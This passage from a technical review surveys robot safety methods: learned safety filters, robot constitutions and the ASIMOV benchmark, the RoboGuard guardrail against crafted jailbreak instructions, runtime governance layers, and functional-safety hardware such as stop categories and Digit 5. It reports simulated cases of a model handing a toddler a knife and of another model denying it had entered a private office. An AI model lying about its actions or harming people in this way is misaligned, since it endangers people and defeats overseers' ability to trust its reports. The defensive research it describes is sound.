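In tests of two kinds of filter on a simulated car, a model predictive shield allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The policies trained with filters ultimately performed at least as well as the unfiltered policies.

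*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends this to robots that compete. Two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its opponent can win by luring it into a mistake.

The S2C method has two stages. The first trains a safety critic and a fallback policy against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The second trains the task policy to win the game in a simulator that includes a safety filter built from the critic and fallback policy. The filter passes actions that the critic rates as safe. Otherwise, it searches for a similar safe action and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The task policy gets no penalty for being corrected, but corrections can make it lose the game,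 so it still has an incentive to avoid them.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that train safety and skill together. They also added S2C's filter to the four policies those methods produced. Each figure comes from 31,200 simulated games.

| Training | Won, filter off | Won, filter on | No violation, filter off | No violation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | Not tested | 76.5% | Not tested | 90.0% |
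| Run ends at first violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |

Adding the filter after training made every policy safer but changed its win rate by less than eight percentage points. Training with the filter from the start produced far more wins at a similar level of safety. S2C was also harder to exploit. Its most successful opponent had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods.

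In a one-attacker, one-defender version, a real Go2 running S2C played ten rounds in each role against a person. As attacker it scored in seven rounds and avoided violations in eight. As defender it held out in seven and avoided violations in nine. The best of the other methods scored in five rounds and held out in six. These samples are small, and S2C's learned filter still allowed violations in a tenth of the simulated games.

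Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, found a similar benefit from training with the filter on. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained with the filter earned an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 when the filter was added only for the test. Their filter also kept a simulated 29-joint humanoid out of protected areas, which stood for people, in 85% of runs that began with a push, compared with 22% for an ordinary walking policy. After a hard push, the robot fell away from the protected area rather than keeping its balance. The learned filter has no formal guarantee, and the tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without measured success rates.

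### The case for removing the filter

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, argue for removing safety filters from teams of robots. A central filter for a team must collect every robot's state and proposed action, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. With 20 robots, one filter calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control cycle, while a filter-free policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. With three robots, the filter took only 0.3 milliseconds. The barrier filter on Muraccioli and colleagues' humanoid was about as fast, so computing time is a weak reason to remove such a filter from a single robot.

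A safety filter's abrupt corrections can cause the distribution shift that *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes, which is a reason to remove the filter. But S2C and FAITH suggest that training the policy with the filter reduces this problem without removing the filter.

Switching off a safety filter after training can leave a robot unable to avoid collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots with a filter and a standard learning algorithm. Without the filter, at least one robot collided in 98.3% of runs. They give two causes. The algorithm learned that driving at an obstacle was a good choice, because the filter had always changed that action into a harmless one. The training data also contained almost no near-collisions, so the policy had never learned how to respond to them.

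Their remedy addresses both causes. The policy learns from the actions the robots executed instead of those it proposed, which reduced collisions to 8.0% of runs. It also learns to copy the filter's outputs in thousands of artificial near-collisions, and with this addition no runs had collisions. Across six settings with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings, the final policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs. A policy trained with three robots and used without retraining in a team of 16 had collisions in 7% of runs in a crowded crossing. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadcopters and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

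Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for policies that run without a barrier filter, on robots that can set their speed directly. The robot goes past the boundary by at most the policy's largest violation of the barrier condition, divided by γ. The same bound applies to errors in a barrier filter's model. The bound is useful only if the violations stay small in every state the robot reaches, and nothing enforces this once the filter is removed.

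### What an ablation would have to show

A policy's dependence on a filter matters only when the filter is missing or wrong. In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, the dependent policy failed in 1.2% of runs with the filter and 61.3% without it, while the best filter-free policy failed in 7.3%. If the filter were unavailable in a fraction q of runs, the dependent policy would fail in (1.2 + 60.1q)% of all runs, so it would fail less often than the filter-free policy as long as q was below about 10%. That threshold would be lower if outages were more likely at dangerous moments, such as when glare blinds the camera near an obstacle. The policy with both the barrier reward and the filter had the fewest failures at every value of q, so on this evidence developers should both train the policy to be safe and keep the filter.

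That test used a very simple robot, and no experiment has settled the question for a complex one. Wu and colleagues did not run S2C with its filter off, so their results show that training with the filter helps, but not how much the finished policy still needs it. A decisive ablation would train the same network without a filter, with a filter only, and with a filter plus either a barrier reward or training to copy the filter's outputs. It would then test each policy with and without the same filter, in familiar conditions and with changed floors, loads and sensor delays. In some runs, the filter would be switched off partway through without warning.

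Removing the filter would be justified if the filter-free policy did its task better than the filtered one and committed severe violations no more often in any of these conditions. If the filter rarely intervened but those few interventions prevented injuries, it should stay. The experiment would have to report severe violations separately, because an average could hide them, and it would need many runs. Researchers would need about 23,500 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Even 1,800 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of one in 600.

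## Rules about the meaning of instructions and actions

A robot's movement can be dangerous because of what the objects are and who is there. A robot arm can carry a full glass over an open laptop without coming close to any object, or hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently, and a barrier filter would change neither movement. Training under a cost limit helps only with hazards that the designers thought to include. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives further examples of such dangers, including a soft toy on a hot stove and peanuts served to someone with a nut allergy. Whether an action is right can also depend on context. Picking up a chainsaw is right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

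Nobody can list every dangerous instruction or action in advance, but language models have learned a great deal about everyday dangers from text. Developers therefore use them to check instructions and plans against general rules before the robot acts. People can write instructions that cause such a model to approve actions the rules forbid, so the check has to withstand deliberate manipulation as well as mistakes.

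### Robot constitutions

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. AutoRT, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that assigns tasks to many robots, used a handwritten one. A language model compared each proposed task with the constitution and rejected unsafe ones before execution (Qin, Luan and colleagues, *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, 2026).

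Handwritten rules tend to miss unusual situations, so Sermanet and colleagues generate rules from data:

1. They take an ordinary picture of a home or office from a camera on a robot or a person.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
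4. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A merging program goes through the rules and adds one to the constitution only if it is new and causes no ethical conflict.

A language model can then amend the rules. It invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover that situation, and repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. After ten rounds, rules tend to be general and wordy.

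### How well constitutions work on questions

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell acceptable instructions from unacceptable ones. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions. Some come with pictures, some are based on injury reports from US emergency departments, and some pose ethical dilemmas. In one part, the model must use a photograph to judge whether "place finger under this" is dangerous. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements.

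Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times. They ran each test in a normal mode and in a mode that simulated a compromised model by inverting what it treated as good and bad, while still requiring it to obey the constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Inverted mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
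| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The study's main score of 84.3% is the average of the two modes for the 128 rules in the last row. In normal mode, those rules raised the score by only 4.1 points, and even this gain is uncertain because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question and the 128 rules had the best average of 339 constitutions on the same test. Two general rules did slightly better in normal mode. Detailed rules helped mainly when the model's own judgement was unreliable, because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" can be applied without any idea of what is good.

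An error rate of 12% would be a serious problem in a home. If errors were equally common for harmless and harmful instructions, a robot given 100 harmless instructions a day would refuse about 12 of them, and it would accept about 12% of harmful ones. Everyday instructions are probably easier to judge than those in the benchmark, so the error rate in homes may be lower.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model check instructions during live video calls. It correctly allowed a person to cut a banana and forbade using the knife on a hand. Another time, it forbade cutting the banana because the fruit was fragile. It also protected an egg as a living thing, but the researchers regard this as a moral question on which people disagree.

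### The gap between judging and acting

A model that gives safe answers in text may still act dangerously when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but in the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

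Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Investigators therefore can't rely on the model's own account and need independent logs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this result doesn't indicate how often they occur in ordinary use.

Tests on physical robots also show few refusals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark that put GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 in control of real two-armed robots and gave each model five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The refusal count does not show how often the arms completed the dangerous tasks.

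*LEASH* (2026) tested six models on a new benchmark, RoboRisk, and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%, depending on the model. It also proposes a safety layer with three checkpoints that can be added to almost any robot with a language-model planner. The planner and all three checkpoints share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

### Safety results for Gemini Robotics

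Google DeepMind has extended ASIMOV from general questions towards the decisions a robot must make. *ARC* (2026) summarises the results of ASIMOV-2.0, which includes questions about the limits of a particular robot, such as its reach and permitted force. When they had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together, all the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (all from 2025), violated constraints in at least 30% of cases.

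The company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, to test the reasoning model that plans a task and calls on the VLA for each step. According to Parada, the reasoning model has to refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. She calls the reasoning model in this release, Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby, but her announcement includes no scores.

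Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, together with an open-source benchmark of resistance to crafted instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models. That figure concerns deliberate misuse, and a robot that resists every malicious instruction may still fail to notice that an innocent request would mean carrying a full glass over a laptop.

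### RoboGuard: turning rules into logic

In a constitution check, one language model both interprets the rules and decides whether the plan obeys them. RoboGuard instead uses a language model to interpret the rules and a conventional program to enforce them (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

Before the robot starts, its designers supply general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works as follows:

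1. The robot's mapping software lists the places and objects it has found and how they are connected.
2. A separate language model reads the rules, the actions and the map. It never receives the user's instruction, which makes it harder to manipulate.
3. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, the notation that shields use for rules about events and their order. If the map contains a construction area, for example, the rule about hazards can become G ¬goto(construction area), or "never go to the construction area".
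4. The software joins the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".
5. A solver turns the formula into a finite set of states and follows the proposed plan through them, action by action. The plan passes if it ends in a state that satisfies the formula.

Suppose the plan is to go to the hall, enter the construction area and inspect a drill. The second action breaks the constraint, so the plan fails. Ravichandran and colleagues say the solver keeps as much of the user's plan as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan unchanged or only the safety formula. It would not keep the trip to the hall and remove the rest.

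Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the solver's output satisfies the formula whatever plan the solver receives, but not that the formula captures every danger. In the experiments, the failures arose when the language model generated the wrong constraints, for instance because it did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, with ten wordings of each. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an unsafe plan.

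| Instruction | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for harm | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Crafted to defeat the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Crafted with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 crafted instructions, all of which had succeeded without it. With 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. In one set of simulated environments, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the language model wrote constraints without first doing the reasoning in step 3.

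The constraints can refer only to actions on the designers' list. The test robot could go to a place, map it or inspect an object, so a constraint could forbid going to the room where a person was, but it could not distinguish a gentle approach from a collision. A constraint to keep a glass of liquid away from a laptop would require an action such as "carry liquid over" on the list, and a map that identified both the liquid and the laptop.

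### Granting and refusing capabilities

Constitutions and RoboGuard both check what the robot intends to do. Qin and colleagues propose a *runtime governance layer*, which also supervises each action as the robot carries it out. Their robot acts only through named capabilities, such as "grasp object". Each capability has a record of its required conditions and permissions, its risk level, how to undo it and where the robot may use it.

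When the planner requests a capability, the layer checks whether the robot may use it in the present environment. It then applies detailed rules and can allow, modify or refuse the request, or refer it to a person. In a room shared with people, for example, it may permit grasping with less force and at lower speed. During execution, a watcher checks for violations and can pause the action, and a recovery program can retry or return to an earlier safe state. The layer logs every decision.

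Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated arm with a mobile base. Half of the 1,000 trials contained an unauthorised request, and the other half introduced a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming close. They compared the design with their own imitations of AutoRT and RoboGuard.

| Result | No checks | RoboGuard imitation | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
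| Unauthorised requests blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations during execution detected | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The first row shows no advantage over a check before execution. The second row mostly reflects the fixed probability of noticing a violation that the researchers gave the watcher in each of four environments. These probabilities averaged 60%. The imitation of RoboGuard scored zero because it had no monitoring during execution. The original RoboGuard does add constraints when its map changes, although it checks plans rather than movements.

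The most worrying result is that the watcher detected people who came too close in only 24.8% of cases. It was designed to respond to them only in the environment labelled as shared with people, so a person who walked into any other environment did not trigger it.

Capabilities also fit VLAs poorly, because VLAs don't divide their work into named skills. Qin and colleagues suggest that a planner could call the VLA for one step at a time, as Google DeepMind's reasoning model does. The layer could then refuse a step such as "hand over the knife". It couldn't control how the VLA moved the knife during a permitted step, so a safety filter would still be needed for that.

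### Missing context

A rule can't protect a person or object that is missing from the robot's description of the scene. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. It added a constraint when the robot found a person. This worked because the robot detected the person in time. If a newspaper covers the laptop and the robot doesn't detect it, the rule about liquids and electronics never applies.

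People also leave things out of their instructions. The woman who asks for tea does not mention that one of her hands is weak. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites PRISM, a benchmark of such unstated intentions, which were a major difficulty for every family of models. According to the paper, no known benchmark tests real robots with real users over several sessions to see whether the robots do what people meant.

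A robot can partly compensate by treating unknown things as dangerous. It might handle every closed cup as if it were full and hot, and ask before handing over anything sharp. Each precaution takes time, and if the robot asks too often, people may start to approve requests without reading them.

### Contradictory rules

In *Runaround*, the 1942 story in which Asimov introduced his laws, a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. The order and the rule to protect itself balance out, and the robot runs in circles. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that generated constitutions can also contain conflicts. A language model given two conflicting rules may not follow the same one each time.

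Rules written in logic can at least be checked for conflicts. Suppose a fire breaks out in a kitchen where someone lies injured. One rule forbids the robot from entering hazardous areas, G ¬goto(kitchen), and another requires it to reach injured people, F goto(kitchen), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". No plan satisfies both rules, and a solver can detect this before the robot moves. But RoboGuard joins all its safety rules into one formula without ranking them, so it would reject every plan. Qin and colleagues' guarantees assume that the rules contain no contradictions.

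Designers therefore have to decide which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and choose a safe response for conflicts they did not foresee. Standing still is often suitable, but a robot that stops in the kitchen doorway may block the only way out.

### Slow verdicts and refusals that never reach the motors

A slow check before the robot starts only makes the user wait, but during execution the robot keeps moving while the model works, so the result may arrive too late, as with camera-based filters. Long constitutions add to the delay. Assuming about four characters per token (the unit in which language models process text), the constitution with the best average in the ASIMOV tests is about 75,000 tokens long, compared with about 3,000 for the 32 rules generated from science fiction. Qin and colleagues' checks before execution took less than a millionth of a second on average, but only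 because somebody had already labelled each capability with its risks and permissions.

Current benchmarks measure only part of the delay between the appearance of a hazard and the robot's response. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, models in ASIMOV-2.0 must predict from a video when to intervene, while RT-Safe keeps a simulated world running as the model computes. Neither measures the full delay on a real robot.

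Even a quick and correct refusal may not affect the robot's motion. In the first version of Figure's Helix, the motion policy reads its goal from shared memory 200 times per second. Suppose the slower model on a robot of this kind recognises the toddler and outputs a sentence refusing to hand over the knife. If nothing replaces the goal in memory or stops the motion policy, the arm keeps moving towards the child. A benchmark that graded only the text would still count the run as safe.

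The refusal must therefore be a command that the motor controller obeys. It must cancel the current skill and delete any actions still in the queue. In Römer and colleagues' tests of path-consistent filtering, for example, the queue could hold about 0.2 seconds of movement. Engineers can also guard against lost messages by making permission expire, so that the controller brings the arm to a safe stop unless it keeps receiving approval.

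Qin and colleagues prove that every request in their design goes through both checks, because the planner has no other route to the motors. On a real robot, engineers would have to show the same for remote control, maintenance software and every learned controller below the checks. They could test the complete robot by bringing a toddler-sized doll into view halfway through a handover and measuring how long the arm takes to stop.

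## Emergency stops, safe distances and safety-rated hardware

A refusal in software protects people only if the motors respond to it. Industrial robots therefore have a separate layer of buttons, sensors, controllers and power switches that can stop the motors whatever the task policy outputs. These parts are *safety-rated*, meaning that engineers have analysed how they can fail and shown that the protective function will still work when needed. This kind of engineering is called *functional safety*.

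### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the motor power.

| Stop category | Motor power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit cuts it at once | A wheeled robot loses power and its brakes clamp |
| 1 | It stays on while the motors brake, then the circuit cuts it | An arm slows down along its path, then its motors switch off |
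| 2 | It stays on during and after the stop | An arm halts and keeps holding a heavy part in the air |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but the machine may coast or drop its load. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine, which usually keeps it on a predictable path. Because the motors may fail to brake, the safety circuit commonly cuts the power after a set time, whether or not the machine has stopped. After a category 2 stop, the motors could still move the machine, so a safety function has to monitor the joints and cut the power if one moves.

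A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually by pressing a red button. The stop must be category 0 or 1, and the robot may start again only after someone resets the button and then gives a separate command. A *protective stop* is usually automatic. For example, a sensor triggers it when a person steps into a monitored area, and the robot may be able to resume work once the area is clear. An emergency stop can't be the main protection, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes two seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels two metres in that time.

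### Performance levels and redundant channels

A *performance level* (PL) grades how reliably a safety function works, from a to e. The grade depends mainly on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act, as when the contacts of a stop button weld shut. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count as dangerous.

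| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Many safety functions on industrial robots have to reach performance level d (PL d). On a robot that works 20 hours a day, a function that just meets PL d would fail dangerously about once in 137 years. A fleet of 500 such robots works 3.65 million hours a year, so it would have three or four of these failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person needs the function before a check or repair restores it.

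Designers usually reach PL d with *redundant channels*, each of which can stop the robot by itself. Pressing the emergency stop opens a contact in each of two circuits, which control separate power switches. A *safety controller*, a computer that runs only the protective functions, compares the two circuits. If one contact has welded shut, the other still stops the robot, and the controller detects the mismatch and prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault.

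Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, which on its own would be PL a, and an automatic check runs every T = 24 hours. The pair fails only if the second channel breaks before the check finds the first fault. If the channels fail independently, the rate is about

λ²T = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is better than PL e requires. But overheating or a shared software error can disable both channels at once. If only 2% of failures have such a common cause, they add 0.02λ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the pair is back at PL d. Designers therefore separate the wiring and often build the two channels from different components.

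A performance level describes the whole chain from sensor to motor. If the rate of dangerous failures is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the power switches, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The complete function reaches only PL c, although each part falls in the PL d range. A controller's PL d rating is therefore not enough to establish how reliable the robot's stop is.

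### How far away a person must be

A robot without a fence can use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which it stops early enough that it is at rest before a person reaches it. The required distance is

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. The robot takes time t_r to react and a further t_s to stop, and it travels d_s while stopping. C allows for parts of the body that reach towards the robot before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

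Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for walking speed. The robot is moving towards the person at 1.0 m/s. It takes 0.2 s to react, then brakes at a constant rate and stops after another 0.5 s.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 1.0 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 m while braking.

The sum is 1.57 m. Adding a typical 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.10 m for sensor error gives 2.52 m, so the robot has to begin stopping when the person is that far away. In a narrow aisle, it would have to stop for everyone who walked past.

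Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, cuts its stopping time to 0.25 s and the distance before allowances from 1.57 m to 0.88 m. Many robots therefore slow down in stages as someone approaches. Slow perception increases the distance. At the original speed, each additional 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm. If the robot relied on a vision-language model whose answer arrived 1.3 s after a person appeared, the full distance, with allowances, would rise from 2.52 m to 5.38 m. The formula gives too little protection if the person runs or the sensor doesn't detect them.

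### Limits on contact

Some robots are allowed to touch people if the contact is gentle enough. The most widely used limits come from ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. These limits are based on the onset of pain, and they are lower when the robot can trap a body part than when the body part can move away.

| Body part | Trapped | Free to move away |
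|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No impact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N |

The force limit for the face is about the weight of 6.6 kg. Separate limits apply to pressure, because a sharp edge can cut the skin with very little force.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring with stiffness k. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing it, the peak force is

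F = v √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h).

The specification gives the chest a moving mass m_h of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. With these values, an arm with an effective mass m_r of 5 kg may hit the chest at up to 0.84 m/s. A 129 kg humanoid that walks into someone with its full mass is limited to a slow shuffle of 0.32 m/s.

### Why a legged robot falls when the power goes

Unlike a wheeled robot, which stays upright without power, a walking robot needs its motors to correct its balance constantly. If a category 0 stop cuts their power, the knees and hips buckle. Brakes can lock the joints instead, but the rigid robot then stays up only if its centre of mass is over its feet and barely moving, which is rarely the case in mid-stride.

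A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a mass at height l = 0.9 m above ankles that exert no force. A small initial lean θ₀ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh( t √(g/l) ),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. A lean of 1° becomes 14° after one second, and the robot hits the floor after about 1.6 seconds. If it weighs 129 kg, the fall releases about 1,100 joules. The chest limit in the contact specification corresponds to about 1.6 joules, so a person underneath would be in danger even if they absorbed only a small part of the energy.

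A category 1 stop prevents the fall as long as balance control works until the robot is stable. On a robot that runs Figure's Helix 02 software, a neural network controls balance, so a learned component has to carry out the stop that the safety circuit orders. If the fault that triggered the stop is in that network, the robot may fall anyway. An empty battery can also cause a fall. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* points out that a two-legged robot without power falls wherever it is, perhaps next to a worker or an exit, whereas a wheeled robot stays in place.

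The separation formula does not cover this hazard, because it treats a stopped robot as harmless. A stationary humanoid 1.8 m tall can topple onto anyone within about 1.8 m, or farther if its arms are raised. Sitting down removes most of the danger but takes time. If the robot reacts in 0.2 s and needs two seconds to sit, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time. To be seated before the person comes within 1.8 m, the robot would have to begin responding when the person was 5.3 m away.

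### Agility's Digit, from a remote button to Digit 5

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a humanoid that carries bins in warehouses and factories. *Built for the Real World*, the company's own history, shows how the risk of falling shaped the robot's hardware. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new danger because a communication fault could make Digit fall. Safety engineers normally cut the power when a signal is lost, because that is the safe state for most machines, but a legged machine can fall when it loses power.

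The 2025 version addressed this with an onboard controller and a category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until Digit can stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit now makes a controlled stop if it loses communication. Agility Robotics' March 2025 announcement also listed emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless handheld control, and FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol that carries safety messages over the robot's internal network.

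Agility Robotics said Digit's safety controller was rated PL d. That rating covers only the controller, but the safety chain also includes sensors, power switches and Digit's ability to stay upright. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) also cites the company as the source of the claim that Digit complies with standards for industrial mobile robots.

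None of this let people work beside Digit, which stayed behind physical barriers. In May 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). She distinguished *cooperative* safety, in which people and robots share a space but don't handle the same things, from *collaborative* safety, in which they may hold the same object.

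Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed for cooperative safety, on 15 September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). The robot is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can carry 22.7 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Its weight is nearly twice the 150 pounds (68 kg) that EHS Today gives as the upper end for humanoids when discussing the danger of a fall.

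Agility says its Digit 5 robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and can steer clear of them, stop or sit down. The company says the robot also signals its next movement with lights and sounds, and that a separate safety controller responds in stages when someone comes too close. No published test results show how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person or how long it takes to sit. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

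Certification was not complete when Agility and the chip maker NVIDIA described their plans in mid-2026. Quartz reported that the companies would first put Digit through an inspection programme run by NVIDIA and then seek certification from an independent body. The September coverage in Claims Journal and 凤凰网 mentions no certificate for the finished robot. Agility's 65,000 hours of commercial operation come from earlier Digits, which worked behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about whether Digit 5 can recognise people and respond in time.

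Agility plans to give selected customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to start commercial sales at the end of that year. It had orders worth more than $300 million by May 2026, but these depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates. Removing the barriers matters commercially because, as the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg, a warehouse can't use 150 robots if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

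Agility has also partnered with FORT Robotics on safety beyond the single robot. FORT will supply a handheld stop device and systems that let Digit detect hazards beyond the range of its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Digit 5 uses an NVIDIA computer, the IGX Thor, to detect people. The IGX Thor is part of Halos for Robotics, a safety platform that NVIDIA launched in June 2026 and based on its earlier work for self-driving cars. The computer's main processors run neural networks. A smaller processor, the *functional safety island*, has its own power, clock and connections, so it can keep running if the main processors crash.

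NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a grade in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. "Capable" means engineers can use the part in a system of that grade. The finished robot still needs its own assessment, which must include the neural networks.

Halos can also use cameras mounted around a building. In this *outside-in* design, the software works as follows:

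1. A neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a worker entering a loading area.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that make the network unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a lost connection or images unlike the training data.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras and discards any that are uncertain or too old.
4. A program with a fixed set of states runs on the safety island and decides whether the robot should stop, change speed or continue.

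NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the safety island temporarily switches off, or *mutes*, the onboard protection. It turns the protection back on as soon as a worker enters the area or the monitor reports a problem with the cameras.

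TÜV Rheinland's inspection of this safety concept is evidence about the design, but a warehouse that adopts the concept still has to show that its own cameras, lighting and forklifts meet its assumptions. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory accredited by the US board ANAB. A robot maker can take the laboratory's certificate to an independent body such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certification. Agility is using the laboratory to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity.

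### May a learned detector carry a safety function?

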